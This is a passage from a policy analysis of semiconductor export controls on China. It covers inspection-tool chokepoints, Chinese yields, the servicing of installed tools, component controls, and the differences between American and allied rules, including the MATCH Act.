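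The software is just as demanding. With 28 trillion pixels per wafer, even one false alarm per billion pixels would produce 28,000 false alarms, too many to review. If engineers make the tool less sensitive, it misses real defects. Tuning it requires examples of real defects and harmless variations from many processes, and KLA has been building that experience since the 1970s. Leading fabs guard their images, so KLA presumably can't pool all of them, but its engineers still learn which methods work. Recent advances in AI should help newcomers sort defect images, but they can't replace missing examples or recover a signal the optics didn't collect.

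KLA has other advantages from selling many kinds of tool. Its software combines data from inspection, metrology and processing equipment, which makes it easier to trace a defect to its source. KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025) and the attached annual report argue that customers care most about tools that fit easily into their existing processes. The company owned more than 8,500 patents in June 2025 and considers none of them essential, so a competitor would gain little from the expiry of any one.

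KLA spent $399 million on research in the second quarter of 2026, about 11% of its revenue, according to its *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). When an analyst on the call asked why process control was harder to copy than other tools, chief executive Richard Wallace cited KLA's combination of different technologies and its close work with customers. He has an interest in saying so, but KLA has gained share even though many companies around the world have tried to enter the market.

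### How far Chinese suppliers have come

In 2019, Chinese firms had 3.4% of world sales of tools for measuring line width, 1.3% for defect inspection, less than 1% for film measurement and none for mask inspection, according to Khan and colleagues. The most advanced Chinese supplier at the time was RSIC, a Shanghai company whose optical tools measured film thickness and line width on 300 mm wafers. Some of its tools were good enough for the 14 nm node.

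Chinese firms have since made more progress in measurement than in inspection. Jingce, a maker of test and measurement equipment, told investors in 2025 that customers had accepted some of its main chipmaking products at 7 nm. Its range includes tools for film thickness, line width and electron-beam review. Its bright-field inspector, the kind of tool in which KLA is strongest, had only reached 14 nm. Skyverse, a Shenzhen company, sells film, overlay and defect inspection tools. When it listed in 2023, fabs had accepted its equipment for 28 nm production, and it was still developing or testing versions for more advanced lines. Its 2024 revenue was about 1.4 billion yuan ($190 million), less than 2% of KLA's revenue from process control.

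One would expect this order from the physics. A film tool measures a known structure at a few dozen places on the wafer, and customers can check its measurements against those of a KLA tool. An inspection tool has to find faults nobody has described in advance, in trillions of pixels, with hardly any false alarms.

Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts the localization rate for metrology and inspection at around 12% in 2025, compared with more than 30% for deposition, and finds that China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end tools. Mask inspection is another weak point, although Chinese fabs don't need the most advanced tools. These inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light and are sold only by Lasertec, but a fab without EUV scanners has no use for them.

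Memory makers may buy a larger share from local suppliers than the average. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America put the question to Wallace, he assumed that Chinese memory companies already spend most of their process control budgets with local suppliers. If so, one reason could be that memory chips are easier to repair. They contain spare rows and columns of cells that can replace faulty ones, so a fab can miss more defects and still sell the chip.

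### What a fab could do without new KLA tools

Khan and colleagues rank process control tools among the most essential and valuable after lithography. The case for treating them as the strongest chokepoint outside lithography rests on KLA's market share and the weakness of Chinese inspection tools. But losing access to etch tools would stop a fab from making chips, while losing access to new inspection tools would only lower its yield.

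The fab would first rely on the KLA tools it already has. Chinese buyers have been stocking up for years. According to the Henry Fund, China accounted for 33% of KLA's revenue in the year to June 2025, which comes to about $4 billion. The share was 39% in the quarter that ended in September 2025, according to *Story Stocks* (2025), a digest for investors. KLA expected export controls to cost it only $300 million to $350 million through the end of 2026, so most of its Chinese business was still legal. These tools can run for many years if the fab can get parts and servicing.

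Older tools miss smaller defects. By a common rule of thumb, the number of defects above a given size falls with the square of that size. A tool that can detect defects down to 30 nm would then find only 44% of those found by a tool with a 20 nm limit. A fab could search for the rest with electron beams, but only in small areas.

It could also spread its existing tools over more wafers by checking batches less often. Castellano values a box of 25 wafers at $544,000 for a 3 nm process. If an etch chamber develops a fault that ruins every wafer, a fab that inspects every box loses one box before it notices, while a fab that inspects every tenth box can lose ten, worth $5.4 million. Wafers at 7 nm are cheaper, but the loss could still be ten times as large with less frequent inspection.

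Fabs can make some measurements with Chinese tools instead, or with Japanese, Dutch and Israeli ones if those governments allow the sales. They can also rely more on test chips and electrical tests, but they then learn more slowly. Suppose a fab relying on these substitutes has 0.2 defects per square centimeter instead of 0.1. The yield of its 8 cm² AI chip is then 20% instead of 45%, so it needs 2.2 times as many wafers to make the same number of good chips.

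Government subsidies can cover the extra cost but can't quickly supply the extra wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that production of Chinese AI chips is limited by how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC can process. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories as a whole were running at 93.7% of capacity when the company announced higher prices in August. When there are no spare wafers, halving the yield halves the supply of chips. Low yield also multiplies the effect of other controls. If a shortage of etch tools halves the number of wafers and a shortage of inspection tools halves the yield, the fab makes a quarter as many good chips.

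### What Chinese yields show

Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so reliable figures are scarce. The most useful public figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. SMIC makes these chips on its 7 nm process, and Huawei's main product, the Ascend 910C, contains two large pieces of silicon of roughly 6.7 cm² each. If the reported yields apply to each piece, the Poisson formula implies that killer defects fell from about 0.24 to 0.14 per square centimeter. TSMC has reported about 0.09 for its own 7 nm process, which would give a yield of 55% for a piece of the same size.

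These estimates are rough. The newspaper's sources may have counted partly working chips as good, and Huawei also obtained some of its silicon from TSMC through an intermediary. But if the figures are even approximately right, SMIC halved its yield gap with TSMC within about a year, while American rules already restricted new tools for its advanced production. It presumably did so mainly with foreign tools it already had, so its progress is little evidence of how well it could raise yields with Chinese ones.

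The evidence below 7 nm is thinner. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC's yields at 5 nm and 7 nm were less than a third of TSMC's. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) described a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. SMIC had packed the circuits more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals. A teardown examines a working chip, so it can't show how many others SMIC discarded. Phone chips are also small enough to be commercially viable at defect densities that would ruin most AI chips.

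Huawei is selling AI chips despite low yields. According to Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, its Ascend chips are on course for about 60% of Chinese AI chip sales by the end of 2026, even though the 910C offers only an estimated 60% to 70% of the H100's performance when running language models. Chinese customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips will pay for worse ones, so a fab can keep running at yields that would bankrupt it in an open market.

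Metrology is therefore a strong chokepoint, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the strongest after lithography. Chinese firms have a smaller share of atomic layer deposition than of metrology, and an advanced fab can't skip that deposition step. Withholding inspection tools would do the most damage when SMIC moves to a new process, because its engineers would have to find many unfamiliar defects with tools designed for larger ones. It would do much less damage to the 7 nm process, which SMIC has been improving for years.

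## Parts, spares and servicing for tools already installed

A fab's installed base, the machines it already has, can keep running only if their parts are regularly replaced. Many of those parts and much of the repair skill come from the foreign toolmaker. People disagree about how fast output would fall if supplier countries withheld both. The United States tried a partial cut-off in October 2022.

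### What wears out

The plasma in an etch chamber attacks the chamber as well as the wafer. In deposition chambers, film builds up on every surface, and the gases that clean it off are corrosive.

| Part | What it does | What goes wrong | Rough life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linings and edge rings | Protect the walls; keep the plasma even at the wafer's edge | Plasma erodes them, and particles flake off | Weeks to months |
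| Seals | Keep air out of the vacuum | Radicals attack the rubber | Months |
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer flat by electric charge and controls its temperature | The ceramic surface wears, so the wafer heats unevenly | A year or more |
| Vacuum pumps | Remove waste gas | Corrosion and solid residue | A year or more between overhauls |
| Valves | Control pressure and gas pulses | Moving parts wear and shed particles | Millions of cycles |
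| Gas-flow controllers | Meter each gas | Readings drift | Years, with recalibration |
| Radio-frequency generators | Power the plasma | Electronics fail or drift | Years |

How long a part lasts depends heavily on the recipe. Atomic layer deposition wears valves especially quickly. The 10 nm film described earlier takes 100 cycles and five minutes, so a chamber running 600 hours a month coats 7,200 wafers and opens its precursor valve 720,000 times.

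The parts that wear out fastest are mostly the easiest to copy. An edge ring is a precisely machined piece of silicon, silicon carbide or quartz, and firms in several countries, including China, can make one. If a ring lasts three weeks, a fab with 332 etch chambers (as in the earlier example) needs about 5,800 a year, an order large enough to attract a local supplier. Chucks and generators are much harder to copy but fail less often, so a fab that loses its foreign suppliers has some time before it runs short of them.

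Equipment companies also station staff at major customers' fabs to manage the tools and respond to problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China... Semiconductor Equipment Firms Begin Halting Support*. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, says their work in China before October 2022 could include planning the facility, installing and repairing tools, and sometimes developing advanced processes under contract. Vendors' engineers know faults from hundreds of fabs, many of which a single fab's own staff have never seen. Vendors also supply software updates and the diagnostic programs their engineers use.

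Parts and servicing are a large business for toolmakers. In fiscal 2024, according to the companies, services brought in about 23% of revenue at Applied Materials and 24% at KLA. Lam Research's customer support business brought in about 40%, though that includes upgrades and some equipment for older processes. A government that bans its own firms from servicing tools therefore costs them income for as long as the tools run.

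### The withdrawal of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing staff from Chinese fabs on October 12, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. KLA and Lam pulled dozens of support staff out of the memory maker YMTC, stopped supporting the tools already installed there and suspended installation of new ones. Applied expected the rules to reduce its sales that quarter by about $400 million, or 6%, according to S&P Global.

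Many people expected serious damage. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC's output was secure for the time being, but that the company would eventually have to cut or even stop production if its engineers could not repair their tools. BNN Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* (2022) reported that an analyst had halved his estimate of SMIC's 2023 growth, and that shares in the Chinese toolmaker NAURA had fallen by the daily limit two days running. Investors evidently thought that NAURA would lose more from the rules than it would gain from customers who could no longer buy American tools.

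There is no good public figure for how much production YMTC lost, or for how long. But it stayed open, and by 2026 it was buying equipment to expand further. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, is a more informative case. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favors stricter controls, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) that American companies had ended all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. Yet SMIC South kept running, expanded and improved its yields.

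McGuire credits tools and maintenance from allied countries. Fortune (2024) reported that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China in March 2024, so 2022 was not a test of a complete cut-off. But Tokyo Electron's engineers can't do much for a Lam etcher or a KLA inspector, so SMIC must have found other ways to maintain its American machines, or replaced them. Its own engineers, stored parts and independent repair firms probably all helped.

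According to a Nikkei Asia report cited by CSIS, YMTC had also begun trying to replace American suppliers in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it. The effort involved more than 800 full-time staff from YMTC and its suppliers.

The withdrawal of servicing may still have slowed the growth of China's advanced logic capacity. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on the five largest toolmakers published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, found that this capacity expanded only to a limited extent after the controls of 2020 and 2022. But bans on new tools began in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to the loss of servicing.

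### Stockpiles of tools and parts

Chinese fabs have responded to the threat of further controls by buying early. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the tools and spare parts they had bought. CSIS infers that many of the tools were still waiting to be installed. A Lam executive described similar stockpiling the following month. McGuire reports that China bought 90 immersion scanners, the most advanced type of DUV scanner, in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

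In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that YMTC and CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had bought enough of ASML's DUV scanners for three years of expansion (自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026)). That figure covers new scanners, so it doesn't show how long the fabs could run without a supply of spare parts. They could take parts from an unused scanner, but would then have one fewer for expansion. The new production lines will also need etch, deposition and inspection tools, for which no comparable figure is public.

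Spare parts are harder to stockpile well than machines. Rubber seals age on the shelf, and a chuck made for one version of a tool may not fit the next. The buyer also has to guess which parts will fail. A fab with three months' supply of one part and three years' supply of the rest can run normally for only three months unless it finds a substitute.

### How output would fall after a cut-off

Suppose each of the fab's 332 etch chambers needs a part, such as a radio-frequency generator, that fails at random, on average once every 24 months. The fab then needs about 14 replacements a month, so with 166 in stock when deliveries stop, it can run normally for a year. Once the stock runs out, every failure permanently stops a chamber, and the share still working t months later is e^(−t/24).

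The table compares this fab with one that holds three times as many spares and with one that can repair half of its failed parts.

| Months after the cut-off | One year of spares | Three years of spares | One year of spares, half of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 36 | 37% | 100% | 78% |
| 48 | 22% | 61% | 61% |
| 60 | 14% | 37% | 47% |

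After four years, the fab that can repair half its failures is doing as well as the one with the larger stock of spare parts, and from then on it does better. In practice, a fab would both stockpile parts and make repairs, and it would keep getting better at repairs.

The fab could also strip parts from failed chambers to repair others. Suppose each chamber needs two such parts, each failing every 24 months on average, and the fab has run out of spares for both. If it leaves failed chambers alone, 37% of all the chambers still work a year later. If it moves good parts between chambers, about 61% do. This assumes that the parts are interchangeable and that moving them takes no time.

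In other respects the calculation understates the damage to the fab. A chamber running with worn parts sheds more particles, and its results drift. If stretching the life of parts doubled killer defects from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimeter, the fab would lose more than half its good AI chips even with every chamber still running. It would lose a much smaller share of its phone chips, so a fab short of parts might switch to making those.

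Losing a few chambers also matters more when few other tools can do the same step. A fab with 80 similar etchers can spread the work when one breaks down, but a fab with only two tools for a particular deposition step can lose half its output if one fails.

### Would a cut-off cripple the fabs or teach them?

McGuire wants to stop allied servicing as well. He argues that this would probably degrade China's existing advanced production, and that if servicing continues, China may be able to sustain its 7 nm output for the foreseeable future. He also thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML.

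The argument against a cut-off is that Chinese engineers would learn from repairing the tools themselves. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years in lithography, makes this case against the MATCH Act, a bill whose Senate version would end servicing of immersion scanners in China. About 350 of these machines, worth more than $25 billion, are running there. If ASML had to stop servicing them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the work, copy the machines part by part and collect operating data that even the fabs can't see today. The author argues that the toolmaker could use this data to learn how ASML improves its machines and eventually build its own.

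This risk is real because a customer who depends on ASML's engineers has a strong reason not to take its scanners apart, and a cut-off would remove that reason. But the author also argues that China is much further from building an advanced scanner than many estimates suggest. If so, copying scanners that ASML no longer services would also be slow. Chinese engineers could learn what the maker achieved by examining a worn lens or laser part, but not how to make another, and scanners could fail faster than they learn to repair them.

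The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends restricting allied servicing at advanced fabs but suggests that the Commerce Department could license servicing that protects the integrity of a controlled machine, such as some scanners. Letting ASML maintain these scanners would reduce the risk of copying, but it would also give up much of the pressure on the fabs.

For etch and deposition tools, both claims are weaker. American servicing at the advanced fabs ended in 2022, and those fabs were still producing years later, so a quick collapse is unlikely as long as they can get parts. Chinese firms also have less left to learn from these tools, since they already make many of their own and have had years to study the foreign ones. KLA's inspection tools are probably more like lithography scanners, because they depend on optics and calibration that few outsiders understand. If every supplier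 country cut off parts and servicing together, the most likely result would be a decline over one to several years, beginning with lower yields on large chips.

### The component makers

How well Chinese firms could make the missing parts depends on the industry that supplies components to toolmakers. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. MKS and Advanced Energy, both American, make the generators that power plasmas, and MKS also makes pressure gauges and gas-flow controllers. The Swiss firm VAT specializes in vacuum valves. Edwards, a Swedish-owned British company, and Japan's Ebara make vacuum pumps. Horiba, also Japanese, is a leading maker of gas-flow controllers.

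Chinese toolmakers have relied on these firms for much the same reason that American ones do, which is that the parts are hard to make reliably. A plasma's electrical behavior changes abruptly when the gas or pressure changes, and the generator has to adjust almost at once, and identically in every chamber. A valve has to open millions of times without shedding particles. The established makers have refined their products over decades, using failure reports from every large toolmaker. A Chinese toolmaker that puts an untested domestic generator into a new etcher gives the fab another reason to reject the etcher. If the toolmaker changes the generator later, the fab may want to repeat some of the qualification.

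Until October 2022, foreign firms could generally sell these components to Chinese toolmakers. The United States has since put most of the toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocks them from buying American parts. But as of November 2025, allied governments restricted only components specially designed for tools whose export to all of China they controlled, according to McGuire. He also says that Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of subsystems and that many tools can take parts from competing vendors. A Chinese toolmaker that can no longer buy an American generator can therefore often switch to a Japanese one.

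### The proposal to control components

On November 20, 2025, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking tools and their components. Its chairman, Bill Huizenga, warned that China was stockpiling both while it could (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2025). Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, testified that Chinese firms could use components not covered by export controls to rebuild advanced tools themselves (Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*). Even some EUV scanner parts were still legal to sell to China.

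McGuire proposed blocking all Chinese toolmakers from getting allied components through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The Select Committee had recommended that the Commerce Department ask the industry which components matter most, confidentially if necessary, and update the list every year. In February 2026, senior lawmakers asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on every component that China can't make itself, according to India Weekly.

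The main argument for the proposal is that it would force Chinese toolmakers to develop many difficult parts at once. It would also make tools in existing fabs harder to maintain, since a pump that fits a Chinese etcher may also fit an American one. According to SemiWiki, the lawmakers worry that Chinese companies use the parts both to repair foreign tools and as models to copy.

Some of the objections came from people who support controls in principle. Ball warned that unilateral restrictions on equipment hurt American firms and help their foreign competitors. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) argues that the existing controls encourage China to develop its own tools and to buy more from third countries. Components seem especially exposed to this problem because they come from more countries than the finished tools do. For example, a ban that left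 out Switzerland would not cover the Swiss supplier VAT.

CSIS points out that China set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, years before the main controls, and that it came to dominate solar cell equipment manufacturing without any American controls. Chinese toolmakers' research spending also grew quickly both before and after 2022. So selling them components would not have stopped them from trying to replace foreign suppliers. A ban could still redirect their effort, though, because a toolmaker that can buy a reliable Japanese pump has little reason to pay to develop a Chinese one.

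It is also hard to decide which parts to control. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the hearing that policymakers should define the loopholes precisely and weigh the harm to American industry, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025). Pumps, valves and generators also go into equipment for making solar cells and displays. NAURA makes both solar equipment and chipmaking tools, so a supplier can't easily tell which a pump will be used in. A control list broad enough to cover the parts that matter would also cover a great deal of ordinary trade.

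Enforcement would also be hard. Wolf said the agency responsible for export controls was short of staff, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that other countries might see new restrictions as a return to the trade war (Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025)).

A supplier's parts may end up in Chinese tools even if the supplier refuses to sell them there. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the first advanced DUV scanner made in China, which SMIC is testing, uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

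## Export rules on chipmaking tools and the need for allies

Under American rules, whether a Chinese fab can legally buy an etcher depends on what the machine can do, who the buyer is, what the buyer makes and where the supplier built the machine. Rules in Japan and the Netherlands depend mostly on what the machine can do, so companies there can sell some tools that their American competitors can't.

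### The legal instruments

An item list restricts products by their technical features. On the Commerce Department's list, entry 3B001 covers many advanced chipmaking machines, and 3B002 covers test and inspection equipment. If BIS, the department's export control agency, requires a license to send a listed item to China, the requirement applies to every buyer there. Toolmakers can easily follow a list because they know what their machines can do, but they can also design around it, since a machine just below the threshold needs no license.

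End-use rules cover any American product, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will help make advanced chips in China. BIS counts logic chips as advanced if they are made at 16/14 nm or below, or if they use FinFET or gate-all-around transistors. For 3D NAND, the threshold is 128 layers. For DRAM, BIS looks mainly at how small and densely packed the memory cells are, a test that replaced an 18 nm half-pitch limit in December 2024. Lam Research can therefore sell an unlisted etcher to a fab that makes 28 nm chips but not to one that makes 7 nm chips. The rules are weak because they depend on what the exporter knows, and a buyer with an advanced process has good reason to hide it.

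The Entity List names particular organizations, and BIS sets a licensing policy for each. These policies can be mild. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it said it would normally refuse licenses for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge the rest case by case.

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. A separate test covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% for exports to China. Almost every chipmaking tool contains chips, and almost every chip was designed or made with American software or machines. The United States can therefore claim authority over nearly any chipmaking tool. How much of that authority it uses is mostly a diplomatic choice.

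Limits on "US persons" apply to American citizens, residents and companies, even when the goods involved are foreign. These limits made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers in October 2022. A year later, BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in closely allied countries, so an American engineer at Tokyo Electron could keep helping Chinese customers.

Finally, BIS can send is-informed letters, as it did to the design software firms in 2025. The letters take effect at once but bind only the companies that receive them.

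### Tool controls since 2022

| Date | Government | Main changes for tools other than lithography |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licenses for certain deposition tools; the end-use rule for advanced fabs; limits on US persons |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licenses for 23 categories of equipment: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography and related steps, 3 for etch, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment and 1 for inspection |
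| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licenses for some atomic layer deposition, epitaxy and insulator deposition tools |
| October 2023 | United States | A longer list of deposition, etch and cleaning tools, close to Japan's |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on 24 more types of tool, including some for metrology, inspection and ion implantation; 140 additions to the Entity List; a foreign direct product rule for tools |
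| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licenses for some metrology and inspection tools |

The lists focus on tools for the newest transistors and the densest memory. In deposition, they cover atomic layer tools for gate metals, epitaxy tools for silicon-germanium, and machines that fill tiny contacts with metals such as cobalt without leaving gaps. In etch, both the American and Japanese lists include tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, which a fab needs to make gate-all-around transistors. The 700 to 1 ratio reported for AMEC's new etcher would be far above that threshold. Japan's single inspection category covers tools for EUV masks, which Chinese fabs have no use for.

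Companies can still sell most other tools to most Chinese buyers. A fab making 28 nm chips can generally buy American sputtering machines, furnaces, conductor etchers and film-thickness gauges without a license, unless the fab or its owner is on a restricted list. But American firms can't sell even these ordinary tools to an advanced fab, while Japanese and Dutch firms usually can if the tool is not on their own government's list.

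The December 2024 rule could have closed that gap, but BIS exempted about 30 countries from it, including Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds that the US government has not substantively updated its chip and tool controls since then.

### Why tools escape controls on particular fabs

A countrywide control requires a supplier to get a license before sending a tool to any buyer in China, while a fab-by-fab control lets the supplier send the same tool to some fabs but not others. Fab-by-fab controls are much harder to enforce, but they cost suppliers less because Chinese fabs buy most of their tools to make older chips.

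Suppose a company in China has an old fab that makes 28 nm chips and a new one that makes 7 nm chips. The old fab legally buys 20 American etchers, and a year later the company moves ten of them to the new fab. American law forbids the move, because the rules also cover transfers within China. But the move doesn't go through customs, and American officials can't inspect a Chinese fab without Beijing's consent. The old fab could also sell the etchers to a dealer, who sells them to a little-known company. Senator Ricketts is the main Senate sponsor of a bill to tighten these controls, and his office describes the existing rules as a patchwork that Beijing easily gets around with front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

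When a company moves a tool to another fab, it has to reinstall the tool, match its chambers to those of the other tools there and qualify it again. An American vendor that still services the old fab may also notice that tools are missing. The company can avoid this by leaving the tools where they are and upgrading the process around them. Many etch and deposition tools for 28 nm chips are also useful at 7 nm, so a mature fab can become an advanced one without importing anything that would have looked suspicious.

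According to TrendForce, the two main ways around the current rules are using mature fabs that are not subject to controls and buying from foreign suppliers whose governments are more lenient.

### Backfilling

Backfilling is the industry's term for a foreign company making a sale that a government has barred its own companies from making. Suppose a Chinese 7 nm fab wants 40 conductor etchers at $5 million each, and the tools are on neither the American nor the Japanese control list. The American end-use rule still bars Lam from selling them. Japan has no equivalent rule, so Tokyo Electron sells the fab comparable etchers and earns the $200 million that would have gone to Lam.

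The fab may still lose time. If it has never used the Japanese tool for that step, qualification could take the usual 18 to 24 months, and the first wafers may have lower yields. If it has already qualified both suppliers, there could be almost no delay. Either way, any disruption happens only once. For its next expansion, the fab orders 40 more Japanese etchers, and Tokyo Electron has more money for research and more data from an advanced fab than it would otherwise have had.

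How much the United States needs its allies therefore depends on the tool. It can do a lot of damage alone by withholding KLA's best inspection tools, because nobody else sells a close equivalent. In dry etch, Tokyo Electron is already one of the largest suppliers and could easily equip a few advanced Chinese fabs. In atomic layer deposition, if the United States imposed a ban without Dutch support, ASM, the market leader, could still sell whatever the Dutch government allowed.

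Servicing has the same gap. According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, even tools they can no longer sell there. American firms can't do this, and ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. American firms are right to complain that this is unfair, but whether ending allied servicing would slow China down is a separate question.

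### Legal purchases, foreign plants and one illegal route

The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024. That was 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five companies' combined sales. Most of these purchases were legal. The committee also found that differences between the American, Japanese and Dutch rules let foreign toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not.

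The total shows that the controls did not stop China from equipping fabs on a huge scale. It is less useful for judging whether the controls held back China's production of advanced chips, because it includes lithography scanners, tools for mature fabs and machines that buyers stockpiled in case of a ban.

American toolmakers have also been shipping more from plants in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. Lower costs and nearness to customers are reason enough to build there, and a shipment from Malaysia to China is not in itself a sign of evasion. But the place of manufacture can change which rules apply:

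- An etcher built in the United States is always subject to the end-use rule, so the company can't sell it to an advanced fab without a license.
- A tool built in Malaysia that meets the thresholds in 3B001 generally needs a license too, because the December 2024 rule covers Malaysia.
- A more ordinary tool built in Malaysia, with few controlled American parts, may fall outside American jurisdiction if the buyer is not one of the listed companies to which BIS applies its strictest rules. The sale can then be legal as long as no American person or company takes part in it.

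In the last case, a company can lawfully make a sale from one plant that would be a crime from another. A government that regards this as a loophole should change the rule rather than treat the company as a smuggler.

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for supplying ion implanters to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 without the required licenses. The company had shipped the equipment from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which assembled it and sent it on to China. BIS still considered the machines American. The penalty was about twice the value of the sales, which should deter this kind of routing if companies expect to be caught. But it came more than three years after the last of those shipments, and SMIC had the tools in the meantime.

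### Subsidiaries and the Hua Hong letters

Until 2025, the Entity List generally didn't cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS named them, so a listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Owners could still avoid this by cutting their stake to 49%, but suppliers would at least have had to find out who owned their customers.

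BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect, following that autumn's truce over rare earths. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026 unless the two governments extended it. As with the controls on design software, the United States gave up a broad restriction soon after imposing it, in return for Chinese concessions on minerals.

BIS then returned to restricting particular fabs. In the week before April 28, 2026, it sent letters to at least a handful of toolmakers ordering them to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Freifeld, who first reported the letters for Reuters, named Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA as the likely recipients. The letters covered tools and other materials for two Hua Hong sites that American officials believed might make China's most sophisticated chips.

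Hua Hong shows how hard it is to tell an advanced fab from a mature one. One of the two sites, Fab 6 in Shanghai, belongs to the group's contract manufacturing business, Huali, whose website lists the fab as 28/22 nm. Yet Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Huali planned to have capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production there from SMIC. The other site, 8a, did not appear on the website and was probably still under construction.

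In principle, the end-use rule already barred American sales to a 7 nm line. But until BIS sent it a letter, a supplier that looked at the website could claim it had no reason to think Fab 6 was anything but a mature-node fab.

The letters came late for Fab 6, where work on 7 nm had begun in 2025. They could do more harm to 8a, since a new fab needs hundreds of machines and has none already installed. But Hua Hong may be able to replace the missing tools with Chinese or other foreign ones. One of Freifeld's sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a fab that was under construction or being refitted to make more advanced chips. Shares in the three American companies fell by 3% to 6% that day. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called the letters an overdue first step that would work only if they also covered shipments from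 American companies' overseas subsidiaries.

Letters are also easy to withdraw. In 2022, BIS sent some to the same three toolmakers and later turned their contents into rules for everyone. According to Freifeld, BIS has used letters fairly often under the second Trump administration but has not always followed them with regulations. A Japanese toolmaker has no reason to follow a letter sent to Lam, and if the United States asks Japan's government to match the policy, officials there may reasonably wonder how long it will last.

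### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is an attempt by Congress to close the gap between American and allied controls and make it harder for an administration to drop the American ones. It would write those controls into law and give allied supplier countries a deadline to adopt equivalent ones. If they miss it, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies.

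The bill exists in several versions. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on April 13, was the broadest. The U.S. House of Representatives' narrower *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) followed a week later. By December 4, Congress had not published the version intended for the annual defense bill, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of its terms.

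| | Senate bill, April | House substitute, April | Defense bill version, as reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools named besides immersion scanners | Cryogenic etch; cobalt deposition; deposition and etch for connections through the silicon; a further class of tools, 3B993 | All tools in 3B001 and 3B002 | Not yet published |
| Servicing at covered fabs | License, with a policy of denial | License | License |
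| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with a possible 90 more | 240 days, with a possible 60 more | 150 days |
| Expiry | None | After five years | Not yet published |

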